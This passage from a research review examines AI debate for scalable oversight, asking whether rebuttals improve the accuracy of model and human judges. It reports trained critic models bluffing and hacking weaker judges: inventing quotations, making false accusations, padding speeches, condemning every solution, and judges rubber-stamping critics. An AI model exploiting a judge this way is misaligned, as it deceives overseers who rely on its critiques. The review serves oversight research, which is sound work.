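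The pace of training also complicates the ABA result. The software picks among the speeches at random, so Alice's solutions get all of the training in A, about half in AB and only about a third in ABA. The formats that train her solutions less also have more stable verdicts, so ABA might look more stable only because Alice has had less practice at fooling the judge by any given step. That would not readily explain ABA's higher accuracy, but the paper presents this comparison as training curves, without the pooled peak figures it gives for A and AB.

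ABA also gives Alice the last word. Bob normally has an advantage because he can tailor his attack to a finished solution. A second speech from Alice might offset that advantage whatever it contained, although the judge was instructed to ignore who spoke last. An experimenter could separate the effect of speaking last from the effect of answering the critique by replacing the rebuttal with a second speech in which Alice restates her solution without having seen the critique.

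One of the paper's sample debates shows how hard it is to tell from a transcript whether a rebuttal affected the verdict. Alice correctly solves a problem about two numbers for which xʸ = yˣ. Bob tells the judge to check a derivative in her solution but doesn't identify a mistake. Alice replies that the derivative is correct and calls his critique "baseless". The weakened judge then rules for her in four short sentences. The paper credits the rebuttal with enabling this verdict, but the judge mentions only her calculation and the weakness of Bob's critique. The derivative also wasn't needed to compute the answer. The judge might have accepted Alice's solution without her rebuttal.

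### How worse arguments could produce better answers

With the standard judge, Bob learned both good and bad habits. He pointed out steps that Alice had skipped or failed to justify, but he also quibbled over wording, such as whether a problem referred to real or complex numbers. Under his default prompt, he was supposed to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. He often did so early in training, but later he rarely conceded anything. A prompt to make the strongest case against Alice led to the same behaviour, since the reward was the same.

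Bob relied mainly on bluffing against the weakened judge. He invented quotations, falsely accused Alice of misreading the problem, and put his claims in bold and capitals. His valid criticisms were almost always that Alice had copied something wrongly. In ABA, Alice answered in the same style and added accusations against Bob. Kenton and colleagues say these behaviours "are not what we would have hoped for", though they regard the better verdicts as tentative evidence that extra speeches help.

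The two findings are compatible because training only requires the judge to score right answers higher than wrong ones. It doesn't require good arguments, or even mostly correct verdicts. The invented numbers below show how many of the judge's eight votes Alice might win late in training.

| Format | Right answer | Wrong answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| AB | 4 | 3 | 1 |
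| ABA | 6 | 4 | 2 |

In A, Alice has learned to persuade the judge of any answer, so she gains nothing extra by being right. In AB, Bob's attacks reduce her votes on every answer, but slightly more on wrong ones, so she still has some reason to be right. In ABA, her reply wins back votes on both right and wrong answers, but more on right ones, because Bob has had to invent his objection and she can show that her solution doesn't contain the words he quoted. When she is wrong, he may have found a real error, and she can respond only with emphasis, such as capital letters.

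This mechanism is possible but not established. Kenton and colleagues say they don't fully understand why debate keeps the judge's performance stable, but they noticed that the weakened judge paid more attention to mathematical details in ABA than in AB. Perhaps even a poor judge has a reason to look at a line when two speakers contradict each other about it.

Another of their tests shows more directly that Alice can improve while Bob lies. They instructed both debaters to mislead the weakened judge in AB debates. Alice soon stopped following this instruction, presumably because correct answers were easier to defend. Bob kept inventing arithmetic errors, which the judge continued to believe. The judge's verdicts were worse than in ordinary debates, but Alice's peak accuracy was about the same.

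A false argument can also lead to a correct verdict in a single case. One of Arcadia Alignment's programming problems concerns a walker who moves at random between neighbouring points until it has visited them all. In the simplest case with two branches, the walker starts at a centre with two outer points. The true average is 5 moves, because the walker takes one move out, one move back, and three more on average to reach the other point. The proposed program gives 6, so it is wrong. One critique rejected the program but incorrectly gave the average as 4, and the judge's confidence in the program fell to zero. A second critique incorrectly gave the average as 6, concluded that the program had passed this test, and left the judge 59% confident in it.

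An honest rebuttal could have misled the judge here. If the program's defender had shown that 4 was incorrect, the judge might have dismissed the objection and accepted a faulty program.

In their blog post, Kenton and colleagues compare Bob to a lawyer who argues as hard as possible whatever the facts, and they count his lies as part of the method working correctly. That is reasonable if the developer will discard him after training, but less reassuring for anyone who wants to keep using the critic to check a model's work. Bluffing may still be harmful, since a critic that found real errors might have made Alice much better. Such a critic may be hard to train, because when the experimenters rewarded one for leading the judge to the true verdict, it improved only slowly.

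### What word limits fixed and what they cost

Bob's lies didn't ruin the training only because the experimenters limited the length of his critiques. In preliminary runs without a limit, his critiques grew longer and he soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured longer speeches. Alice's accuracy then collapsed. If Bob wins every vote, Alice gets no reward whether her answer is right or wrong, so she can't learn from the judge's verdicts which is better.

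Kenton and colleagues therefore limited critiques and rebuttals to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and deducted reward in proportion to any excess. Alice's original solution had no limit, and neither did the debaters' private reasoning, which the judge could not read. Peak accuracy in AB was similar at all three lengths. At 150 words, Bob became more aggressive and occasionally dominated, but Alice's accuracy remained stable.

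A short critique can't explain every kind of error. Fifty words are enough to say that a minus sign disappears in the fourth line, but they may not be enough to explain why a list of cases is incomplete and how the missing one changes the answer. The judge would then accept some subtly wrong solutions, and Alice would learn from those wrong verdicts. Kenton and colleagues raise this as a likely drawback but didn't measure it. They think that critics will hack the judge unless something restrains them, and they want to find a restraint that leaves more room for explanation.

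More speeches might be one way to do that. In the long calculation earlier in the report, Bob never needed more than a few words at a time, because each exchange halved the disputed stretch. ABA has only one exchange, so Bob has to find the flaw and explain it in a single short speech. A rebuttal might also make longer critiques safer by giving Alice a chance to expose the padding, but the published comparisons don't test that.

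### When the critic gets the last word

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with those of Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained debaters on mathematics and found that accuracy rose while the critic learned to exploit the judge. Carro and colleagues cite the same work when they call judge exploitation "an open challenge" for debate training.

The debaters in that experiment were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the weaker of two judges was Llama 3.1 8B. One format had a solution and a critique. The other added a rebuttal by the solver and then a final speech by the critic. With the weaker judge, training in either format made the solver more accurate than training without a critic, but less accurate than training on correct answers.

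In the longer format, the weaker judge's verdicts got much worse after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh language. It had also learned to agree with the solution in its first speech and attack it in its last, so the rebuttal came before there was any objection to answer.

Even so, the solver kept improving, which can happen when a critic lowers the scores of right and wrong answers alike. However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the rebuttal, because the longer format adds two speeches, and the second is a critic speech that the solver can't answer. The published curves also come from a single run of each format.

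The order of speeches may explain part of the contrast with ABA, where Bob has to commit himself before Alice gives the last speech. Length may also explain part of it, since each speech could run to 768 tokens (fragments of words), several times the limits that Kenton and colleagues imposed. Their own explanation is that the Qwen model could already solve and judge most of the problems before training, so it had less to learn about mathematics. They think this led the other team to restrict the model's reasoning artificially.

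### Selecting rebuttals instead of training them

Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment selected answers by a weaker judge's confidence instead of training a model. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, or about 52,500 speeches in all. The judge scored every exchange.

They imitated training with a rule called *best-of-n*: draw n speeches at random and keep the one that scores best for its side. In a pool of N solutions, the one ranked kth from the bottom is the winner with probability

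(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ

With 50 solutions and n set to 10, the top-scoring solution is selected about 18% of the time, compared with 2% for a random choice. Raising n imitates more training. The experimenters could strengthen each role separately by applying the same rule to critiques, favoring those that lowered the judge's score, and to rebuttals, favoring those that raised it.

Adding a rebuttal helped on programming tasks and grid puzzles but did harm on formal proofs. On all three, using the most persuasive rebuttals rather than ordinary ones made almost no difference. Extra computation alone does not explain the gains on programming and puzzles, because the solver did less well with a matching amount of extra thinking than with debate. On formal proofs, the extra thinking worked better than debate.

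On the programming tasks, the experimenters also let the judge reason in writing before it answered. This helped the judge select answers when it read only the solution, but otherwise changed little. The debate speeches remained more useful than the judge's own extra reasoning, probably because a much stronger model had written them. This suggests that the gap in ability between judge and debaters may matter more than whether the judge reasons. The test covered only ten questions, so it is weak evidence against Kenton and colleagues' explanation that rebuttals matter because the judge can't reason.

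Of the three experiments, this one comes closest to isolating the effect of the rebuttal, because the solutions don't have to change when rebuttals are added. But a solution's score is then averaged over as many as 1,000 exchanges instead of 50, and averaging more readings by a noisy judge would improve the selection even if the rebuttals themselves didn't help. In a follow-up analysis, averaging over several critiques and rebuttals had a large effect. Picking the most damaging critiques and the most persuasive rebuttals had little effect, except on programming tasks when the debate included a rebuttal.

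Selection also can't reproduce what happened to Bob, because it can only choose among speeches that Sonnet 4.6 already writes. Training can gradually produce a habit that the original model almost never showed, such as inventing quotations. If rebuttals are mainly useful for answering tricks that a critic learns during training, selection will tend to underestimate their value.

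## Whether human judges respond to rebuttals differently from model judges

The judges in the previous section were all models, but Irving and colleagues designed debate with human judges in mind. A person who reads an objection can go back and reconsider the original claim, which a model can't do if it has to answer at once. Several experiments have found that people judge more accurately after a debate. But most compare a whole debate with another format, so they don't show whether the rebuttals caused the improvement. One experiment did measure what rebuttals add for human judges and found no benefit.

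### Adding one round of rebuttals

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues first tested debates without rebuttals, in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022). They paid experienced writers to read QuALITY stories and argue for one of two answers to each question, in at most 500 characters and with up to three short quotations. The 194 judges, recruited online, could open the whole story but had only 90 seconds, far too little time to read about 5,000 words. Depending on the round, a judge saw the story alone, with the quotations for both answers, or with both the quotations and the arguments. Neither writer had seen the other's argument, so the version with arguments was a form of double consultancy.

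The quotations improved accuracy, but adding the arguments did not improve it further. On the roughly half of questions where the wrong answer passed both of the experimenters' tests for being tempting, accuracy was 68.0% with the story alone, 73.3% with the quotations, and 71.7% with the quotations and the arguments.

Human judges seem to have spent little time on the arguments. Those who had two full-length arguments, about 170 words in total, typically took only three seconds longer than those who had just the quotations, so they must have skimmed the arguments or spent less time on the story. Of the 91 judges who answered a survey, 21 said they had ignored the arguments from the start or given up on them as misleading. Judges who ignored the arguments were about as accurate as those who read them.

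The experimenters suspected that the arguments had failed because neither addressed the other's weaknesses. They tested this in a second experiment, reported in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). New writers read the existing arguments and wrote a rebuttal to one of them, with instructions to respond to that argument rather than simply support the other answer. Each question then had two arguments and two rebuttals.

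The sixteen judges were the more accurate half of a pilot group. They could again open the story, this time for up to five minutes per verdict. They gave one verdict after the first arguments and another after the rebuttals. In a comparison condition, they saw only the story and quotations, with no arguments, and also gave two verdicts. They could abstain, which the pay scheme at first made worthwhile for a judge who was less than 60% sure. The experimenters later raised that threshold to 75%.

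| What the judge read besides the story | Abstain if less sure than | Right, first verdict | Right, second verdict | Wrong, first verdict | Wrong, second verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotations only | 60% | 74.8% | 74.8% | 17.1% | 17.5% |
| Quotations and arguments | 60% | 72.8% | 72.2% | 20.4% | 20.7% |
| Quotations only | 75% | 63.3% | 66.7% | 13.7% | 13.7% |
| Quotations and arguments | 75% | 60.6% | 64.7% | 13.3% | 13.3% |

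Right verdicts rose by 4.1 percentage points when judges saw rebuttals (last row), but they also rose by 3.4 points when judges saw neither arguments nor rebuttals, so most of the improvement came from having a second look. When the experimenters excluded abstentions, neither the arguments nor the rebuttals significantly affected accuracy.

This is the only human experiment discussed here that varied the rebuttals. Its result resembles Arnesen and colleagues' finding that a model judge was as accurate after one speech per side as after two. But the experiment was small, and the totals don't give the flip rate, so changes in both directions may have cancelled out.

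Poor rebuttals are an unlikely explanation. The researchers checked the material for four stories and found that 90% of the rebuttals for right answers and 85% of those for wrong answers clearly responded to the first argument. They rated the quality of the rebuttals 7.9 out of 10 for right answers and 7.1 for wrong answers. Lack of time is also an unlikely explanation. In the pilot, where judges couldn't yet open the story, these sixteen judges typically needed 73 seconds for the first arguments and 56 seconds for the rebuttals.

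A more plausible reason is that the rebuttals added little that judges couldn't already see. In one example, the question is about an alien ship's main concern, and the wrong answer is that it is taking its passengers to bounty hunters. The first argument for the right answer pre-emptively refutes this with the main objection, that the story never mentions bounty hunters. The rebuttal on the same side repeats the objection and adds a quotation in which the ship explains that its masters want to question and examine the passengers.

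The wrong side also got an equally long rebuttal, which nobody could answer. Its writer earned 75 cents for each judge they fooled, while a writer on the right side earned 20 cents for each judge they convinced. Some questions also asked for an interpretation, such as the mood of a story, and the researchers thought both answers to these could be defended. Rebuttals are less useful on such questions because the opponent hasn't clearly made a mistake.

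### Longer debates with questions from the judge

Michael and colleagues got a better result a year later. Their debaters and judges were mostly members of a university debating team and of the research group, and judges could not read the story themselves. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, a statistically significant difference. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies.

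After each round, the judge could question the speakers, state a probability for each answer, and either stop or continue. The judge's score was

log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the final probability given to the right answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who stops at once with 50% on each answer scores −1. One who continues twice and ends with 90% on the right answer scores about −0.25. So it was worth reading another round only if it seemed likely to be informative.

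This experiment compared debate and consultancy as whole formats. In both, the judge could ask questions, couldn't see the story and controlled the length. But there was no double consultancy, so we can't tell how much of the ten-point gap came from the second case and how much from the rebuttals.

The contrast with the two-turn experiment is even harder to interpret because several conditions changed at once. Judges could not see the story, so they depended on the debaters for evidence. They could also ask questions to draw out a missing passage or clear up a misunderstanding. Because the debates had no fixed length, debaters had a reason to avoid claims that an opponent might expose in the next round. Michael and colleagues suggest all three as reasons for their better result. Any of them could have made rebuttals more useful, or raised accuracy even if judges ignored the rebuttals.

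In one of the published debates, the debaters disagree about why a Russian spy called Pashkov sold small arms to two Cubans. Debater A says he wanted scapegoats, and Debater B says he wanted the Cubans to make trouble for the Americans. B quotes Pashkov telling the Cubans that he favours any disturbance near the United States, and the judge puts 70% on B. After some questions from the judge, A replies that this conversation came before Pashkov betrayed the Cubans, and quotes the passage where he leaves their invoice in a stolen car. The judge moves to 99% for A, explaining that A's evidence comes later in the story and that "B hasn't contested any of it".

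A's last speech answered the judge, rebutted B and supplied a new quotation, so we can't tell which of these mattered most. In a consultancy on the same question, the consultant defended the wrong answer through eleven speeches and never mentioned that Pashkov had planted the invoice, a fact the opponent had supplied in the debate. The judge in the consultancy never learned this and chose the wrong answer with 60% confidence.

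In the comment about B, the judge treats an opponent's silence as evidence, much as some scoring rules for debate do. Michael and colleagues use the same idea to explain why judges were less accurate with consultants than with debaters, even though consultants quoted more of the story per round. If they are right, a judge could learn from a later round even if nobody refutes anything in it. Cutting a later round from the transcript would remove the opponent's silence as well as any rebuttals.

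Judges said in discussions that consultancies felt much harder to decide, because they couldn't tell whether the consultant was lying or hiding a passage. They also tended to vote firmly against a debater caught in an obvious lie, although nobody had told them to, which is some evidence that they used refutation. The judges also explained each verdict on a feedback form. Such explanations are an uncertain guide to what persuaded a judge, and hindsight could have affected these because the judges wrote them after learning the right answer.

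The researchers' analysis of about 24 wrong verdicts suggests that rebuttals played a modest role. In roughly six debates, the judge had stopped after a single round, before either side could reply to the other. In about five, the honest debater had failed to respond to the opponent, and in about nine, the judge had missed a clear argument by the honest debater. But the researchers classified only the wrong verdicts. If many correct verdicts also came after one round, stopping early may have done little harm.

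Michael and colleagues repeated the comparison with GPT-4 as the debater and consultant. Human judges were right in 78% of these debates and 80% of the consultancies, so debate no longer had an advantage. On a five-point scale for how well debaters engaged with each other's arguments, judges rated the GPT-4 debaters 1.6 and the human debaters 2.5. If rebuttals matter, we would expect weaker engagement to reduce debate's advantage, but GPT-4 also revealed only about a third as much new text per round, which could explain the result too. Current models also argue far better than GPT-4. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) also examines debates in free-form text.

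### Debate misleads fewer people who were already right

Two more recent experiments recorded each person's verdict before and after a debate between models. Carro and colleagues collected 507 human decisions across five experiments, and in some of these, judges also discussed the debate with other people or with models. As mentioned earlier, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among 92 people who each read one finished debate. Another 80 people questioned a single consultant, and their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. All debates had three rounds, so this experiment also compared whole formats without varying the rebuttals.

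The 16-point rise probably overstates the usual effect. Another 232 people read the same kind of debate, and before they discussed it with others, their accuracy had risen by 11 points in one experiment and 4 in the other. Across all 324 people, accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%. The comparison with consultancy is also uncertain. A simple test on the two final scores, 57.6% and 48.8%, gives a p-value of about 0.25. The same kind of test on the changes in score gives about 0.03, but the debate group started ten points lower and had more room to improve.

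Still, the result helps with one problem left by the earlier experiments, because it shows that human judges can gain from debate without questioning the debaters. The debate group improved more than the consultancy group, even though only the consultancy group could ask questions.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people with strong opinions about COVID-19, 34 with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, whether specific claims about the disease were true. Two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides for three rounds, citing sources, and the judge could question them. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancies. This study also compared whole formats, so it did not isolate the effect of rebuttals.

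Debate raised accuracy by about seven points both for people with mainstream views and for sceptics. Final accuracy was 15.2 points higher with debate than with consultancy for people with mainstream views, but only 4.7 points higher for sceptics, a difference that was not statistically significant. The gap was larger for people with mainstream views because consultancy lowered their accuracy by 7.5 points, while it raised that of sceptics by 5.

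The figures in both papers also allow us to count how many verdicts changed in each direction.

| Experiment and format | Verdicts | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Net change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 92 | 4 | 19 | +16.3 points |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 80 | 18 | 16 | −2.5 points |
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 448 | 43 | 74 | +6.9 points |
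| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 448 | 85 | 79 | −1.3 points |

In both experiments, consultancy changed more people's minds than debate did, but with no benefit. It also made people more confident. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100 after consultancy, a larger increase than after debate.

Debate's advantage over consultancy came from people who started with the right answer. In the first experiment, debate led 11% of them to abandon it, compared with 44% for consultancy. In the second, the figures were 15% and 31%. Debate was no better than consultancy at correcting mistakes. Among people who started with the wrong answer, debate corrected 35% in the first experiment and 45% in the second, while consultancy corrected 41% and 46%.

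An opponent protects judges from a false case but also makes a true one less persuasive. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, consultants argued without an opponent. Those arguing for the wrong answer talked judges out of the right one in 51% of the sessions where the judge had started with it. Consultants arguing for the right answer corrected 75% of the judges who had started with the wrong one, compared with 45% in debate.

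Rebuttals could provide that protection, but so could a second one-sided case. The debaters did argue against each other's evidence. Two models that classified persuasive techniques detected the use of conflicting evidence in about 67% of debates and in 43% to 56% of consultancies, depending on the group. These counts don't show that the technique changed anyone's mind.

### People and models judging the same kinds of debate

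Carro and colleagues found clearer gains from debate for people than for models. The difference was largest among judges who started with a false general belief, such as the belief that nobody has ever built a supersonic aircraft. Debate raised the accuracy of 45 such people from 20.0% to 44.4%, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 became less accurate after being given false beliefs.

But the people and the models are hard to compare because the people held their beliefs, while the models were instructed to adopt theirs. The models were told to answer authentically from the assigned point of view, but also to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that kept the false belief may have been following the first instruction rather than failing to understand the argument. Results also varied between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, assigned false beliefs in the same way, improved from 3.5% to 20.2%.

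Without assigned beliefs, the larger models already knew most of the answers. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, rose from 92.9% to 96.0%, which was not a significant change. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. By that explanation, people gained more because they knew less about the topics, and they may have been no better at using rebuttals.

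The COVID-19 debates don't show the same divide. After a debate, GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time, a small Qwen model 70.7%, and people 70.1%. The Qwen model did 19 points better with debate than with consultancy, compared with ten points for people. GPT-4o reached 78.5% when both it and the debaters had the human judges' demographic details and opinions.

People and models can be similarly accurate and still reach different verdicts. Without those personal details, GPT-4o agreed with the human judge on 67.9% of debates. Two judges who are each right about 70% of the time would agree on 58% even if their mistakes were unrelated. Where GPT-4o and the human judges disagreed, they may have been responding to different parts of the debate. Rebuttals could be one of those parts, but neither experiment showed people and models the same debates with the rebuttals removed.

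## Whether debaters fail to refute or judges fail to check

When rebuttals leave a judge's accuracy unchanged, the rebuttals may be poor, the judge may be ignoring good ones, or the judge may have had the right answer before the rebuttals began. Training better debaters helps if the rebuttals are poor, but not if the judge doesn't check what it reads. If the judge already has the right answer, a developer can drop the rebuttals and save money.

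### What each explanation predicts

In the counting problem from the start of the report, Debater A defends 83 and Debater B defends 67. Suppose the verdict is the same with and without the second speeches. B's rebuttal might be poor, only insisting that 67 is right. B might instead name the 16 numbers that A counted twice, and the judge might vote for 83 anyway. Or the judge might have already noticed from the openings that 6 is on both lists, so the second speech wasn't needed.

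| Explanation | Verdicts before the rebuttals | If an expert rewrites the rebuttals | The judge's written reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rebuttals are poor | Many are wrong | Accuracy rises | It tests the objections and finds little in them |
| The judge ignores good rebuttals | Many are wrong | Accuracy stays the same | It repeats or skips objections without testing them |
| The judge already knows the answer | Nearly all are right | Accuracy stays the same | It has confirmed the answer before reaching the rebuttals |

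The same experiment can contain all three, since a judge may know the answers to easy questions and ignore good arguments on hard ones.

A good speech can also have a small effect because the judge is strong. In the programming debates of Elasky and colleagues, critiques helped the weaker Qwen judge a lot but added little for the stronger one, which could already find more of the errors itself.

### How often judges checked the answer

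Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus read the judges' written verdicts and fill in a questionnaire about each one. A verdict counted as checked if the judge did its own work, such as tracing the program, working out the puzzle's rule from the examples or building a counterexample. Restating a debater's claim or accepting an answer because both debaters agreed on it did not count. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts that included a check.

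| Pair and task | Answer alone | Full consultancy | Openings-only debate | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger Qwen, code | 94 | 99 | 97 | 98 |
| Gemini, puzzles | 78 | 88 | 100 | 91 |
| Opus, puzzles | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| gpt-oss, code | 67 | 82 | 16 | 31 |
| Smaller Qwen, code | 61 | 67 | 25 | 53 |

In the three pairs that gained from debate, judges checked in at least 91% of these verdicts when a critic was present. The other two judges checked much less often with a critic than without one. They seem to have relied on the critic's opinion instead of checking for themselves.

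Elasky and colleagues describe the null results for those two pairs as failures to use the critic's signal. This is only partly convincing, because the critics provided little useful signal. The gpt-oss critic took the wrong side on 20.3% of problems, while its judge was wrong on only 16.7% after reading the answer alone. A more careful judge might still have benefited from the critic's better objections, but simply trusting this critic would have made the judge less accurate.

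The table also shows that both of these judges checked more often when they read the rebuttals. The rate rose from 25% to 53% for the smaller Qwen pair and from 16% to 31% for gpt-oss, but the error rates barely changed. Rebuttals may have prompted these judges to check more without making them good at checking.

Checking rates from a single automated reviewer should be read with some caution. Elasky and colleagues didn't compare its labels with a human's, and each figure for the code tasks rests on 51 to 89 verdicts, which gives a margin of error of about 10 to 13 percentage points. They also added categories during the review without rechecking earlier transcripts, so they may have undercounted the rarer behaviours. One of the judges was a Claude Opus model, and a reviewer from the same family may rate it too favourably.

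They argue that large contrasts, such as the fall from 82% to 16%, would remain even with a bias that affects all formats equally. A bias specific to debate would not cancel out, and the reviewer could have one, because a judge that traces a program and reaches the critic's conclusion can look much like one that copies the critic's trace. But the same difficulty applied to the larger Qwen judge, whose rate didn't fall, so the reviewer's confusion is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

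A judge may also write out a check that plays no part in its decision. The reviewer used the term "verification theater" for one judge's table of ticks, which supported a wrong verdict and included a tick for a safeguard that had nothing to do with whether the program's output was right.

An experiment by Kenton and colleagues (2026) suggests that a critic can encourage the judge to check solutions. When they trained a solver without a critic, the judge's replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The judge never changed, so the solver must have learned to write solutions that the judge would scrutinize less. With a critic, the judge continued to work through the solution step by step.

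### Good rebuttals ignored and bad ones repeated

In one of the gpt-oss debates, the judge ignored a good rebuttal. The proposed program printed 4 when the input was 0, but the correct output was 1. The critic raised this case in its final speech, although it misreported the program's output as 0. The judge then drew up a table in which the program, given 0, printed 1 under a special rule that did not exist. The judge used its verdict to answer an earlier point by the critic and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

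In other debates, the critic ignored the proposer's correction. A critic from the larger Qwen pair traced a correct program by hand but left out the step that lowers a counter at the end of each cycle, so it concluded that the program printed −1 instead of 3. The proposer pointed out the missing step, and the critic repeated the same faulty trace. On a puzzle, an Opus critic misread a 6 in the proposer's grid as a 7 and called it an illegal colour. It stood by this even after the proposer quoted the row.

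Such mistakes were much rarer on puzzles than on code, where the smaller Qwen pair's critic rejected a correct answer in 10.7% of debates. Elasky and colleagues suggest that several worked examples quickly expose a false rule for a puzzle, whereas a false trace looks plausible to a judge that can't run the program. A sound rebuttal should therefore help more on code, if the judge checks it against the program.

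Judges that do check can make mistakes. In another programming debate, both debaters correctly said that the solution worked, but the larger Qwen judge claimed that one line would overwrite the end of a list, when the line just above it prevented this. The judge then traced one example twice and got two different results, both wrong.

Elasky and colleagues sampled cases where the judge had accepted an answer that both debaters endorsed, then rejected it after reading the rebuttals. In these cases, the judge tended to invent its own counterexample, often with arithmetic mistakes. An experimenter who counts changed verdicts would credit these changes to the rebuttals, although neither debater had refuted anything.

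### When the critic is wrong

Judges can seem diligent when the critic is right and still agree with the critic when it is wrong. In the later version of their article, Elasky and colleagues compared these two situations by the judge's recall, which is the share of cases of a given kind that the judge classifies correctly.

| Pair | Recall when the critic was right | Recall when the critic was wrong |
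|---|---|---|
| Larger Qwen | 0.875 | 0.466 |
| gpt-oss | 0.903 | 0.564 |
| Smaller Qwen | 0.775 | 0.522 |

They conclude that the judges are probably "just rubber stamping" much of the time, even though the prompt told them to verify the solution and be critical of both sides. A judge that always copied the critic's verdict would score 1 when the critic was right and 0 when it was wrong. These judges did not always copy the verdict, but they were still much less reliable when the critic had made a mistake.

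Harder questions could account for part of the drop, because critics tend to make mistakes on questions that are hard for everyone, including the judge. Elasky and colleagues mention this as a reason not to compare one pair with another, but it also affects the comparison within each pair.

Suppose a judge ignores the critic. The judge and the critic are each right 95% of the time on 80 easy questions and 30% of the time on 20 misleading ones, and within each group their mistakes are unrelated. The critic will be right on about 82 questions, and the judge will be right on 90% of those. On the other 18, the judge will be right only 44% of the time, about half as often, even though it never defers to the critic.

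The judge and critic came from the same model family, so they are more likely to share difficulties of this kind. A better test would compare the judge's verdicts with and without the critique on the questions that the critic got wrong. If the judge did well alone and badly after reading the critique, the critique must have misled it.

The checking rates and the recall figures also describe different verdicts. Elasky and colleagues reported checking for correct verdicts, in debates where the critic was usually right, whereas the drop in recall comes from wrong verdicts. The reviewer found real checking in only a minority of the larger Qwen judge's errors in debate. On the puzzles, judges who accepted a wrong answer had nearly always adopted the proposer's rule and gone through the proposer's worked examples, without checking the rule against the held-out test grid. The judges may therefore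 check well when a debater gives them something useful to check, but poorly when both debaters mislead them.

### A critic that can find the truth but struggles to convey it

Kenton and colleagues (2026) tested whether their critic, Bob, was limited by his own ability or by the judge. They stopped training the solver, Alice, and used the correct answers to train Bob on her solutions in two ways. In one version, they rewarded him for correctly classifying each solution as right or wrong. In the other, they rewarded him for leading the judge to the correct verdict.

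Bob learned to classify solutions reasonably well, including on problems held back from training, but he improved only slowly at leading the judge to the truth. So he could often tell whether Alice was right before he could convince the judge.

The most obvious explanation is that the judge was the obstacle. Kenton and colleagues suggest that it may have stuck to its first assessment, or that its votes may have been too noisy for Bob to learn what worked, but they didn't investigate the cause. The noise could be large. Suppose the judge votes correctly 70% of the time and a better critique would raise this to 75%. With the eight votes per exchange used in their main experiment, chance alone would typically move the average by about 16 points, three times the improvement Bob needs to detect.

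The judge's resistance to changing its answer can't be the whole explanation, because in early runs without word limits Bob won on almost every problem by writing at length. The judge could be persuaded, but more readily by long arguments than by correct ones.

Bob may also have been poor at explaining errors. Recognizing that a solution is wrong is easier than explaining why, and the classification test measured only recognition. If Bob had the same weakness as Saunders and colleagues' models, he would classify solutions well but struggle to persuade even an ideal judge.

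The persuasion task was also harder than ordinary debate, because Bob had to defend Alice when she was right and refute her when she was wrong, whereas the critic in the main experiment was rewarded only for winning votes against her. The rewards in the two tasks aren't directly comparable, so the gap between the learning curves doesn't measure how much the judge lost. An experimenter could test whether the errors came from Bob's explanations or from the judge by giving the same judge critiques written by mathematicians. If the judge still reached the wrong verdicts, Bob's explanations would not be the cause.

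### Do judges give way too easily?

If a judge ignores rebuttals, the order of speakers should not affect its verdicts. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had four models debate 145 questions with no agreed answer. Most were moral dilemmas, such as whether a scientist should continue a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker model, chose the winner. In sequential debates, the second speaker won significantly more than half the time in five of the six pairings of models.

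The second speaker's rebuttal goes unanswered and is also the last thing the judge reads. The experimenters couldn't separate these two advantages by swapping the speeches, because the second speech replies to the first. If the second speaker benefited because the rebuttal went unanswered, the judge was responding to refutation, but speaking order determined who benefited. Because the questions had no correct answers, the experiment can't show whether speaking last made verdicts worse.

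Order itself affects newer judges less. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, asked models to choose the better of two answers, then swapped the answers' positions. Beyond chance changes, swapping altered at most 6 in 100 verdicts for language models from 2026, compared with 21 and 37 in 100 for two judges from 2024. Speaking last may still help a debater persuade a current judge, but probably because of what the debater says in that turn.

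The speeches in the moral debates mattered less than the second speaker's success suggests. The judge chose the same side 84% to 86% of the time when different models debated the same question. Random choices would give about 60%, since one side always comes out ahead by chance. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge's prior beliefs played a large part. It could also mean that some sides are easier to defend.

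Results on the debaters' own opinions suggest the same. Debaters won more often when they argued for the side they had chosen before the debates, even though GPT-5 rated their arguments for the other side as clearer, more relevant and more aggressive towards the opponent. Perhaps the judge shared the debaters' opinions.

Chatbots have a reputation for abandoning correct answers when users object, so model judges might also yield to any confident rebuttal. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) describes a way to test whether models treat an objection in conversation the same way they treat a competing answer when judging. A model first answers a question. In one condition, a user then objects with a conflicting answer. In the other, the model sees the question and both answers at once and picks the more accurate one. The hypothesis is that models concede more readily in the conversation.

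A debate judge normally reads both sides without taking part and has no user to please, so evidence that models give in to users is a poor guide to how they will treat a rebuttal in a finished transcript. It may be a better guide to consultancy, where the judge often talks to the consultant directly.

### Planted fallacies

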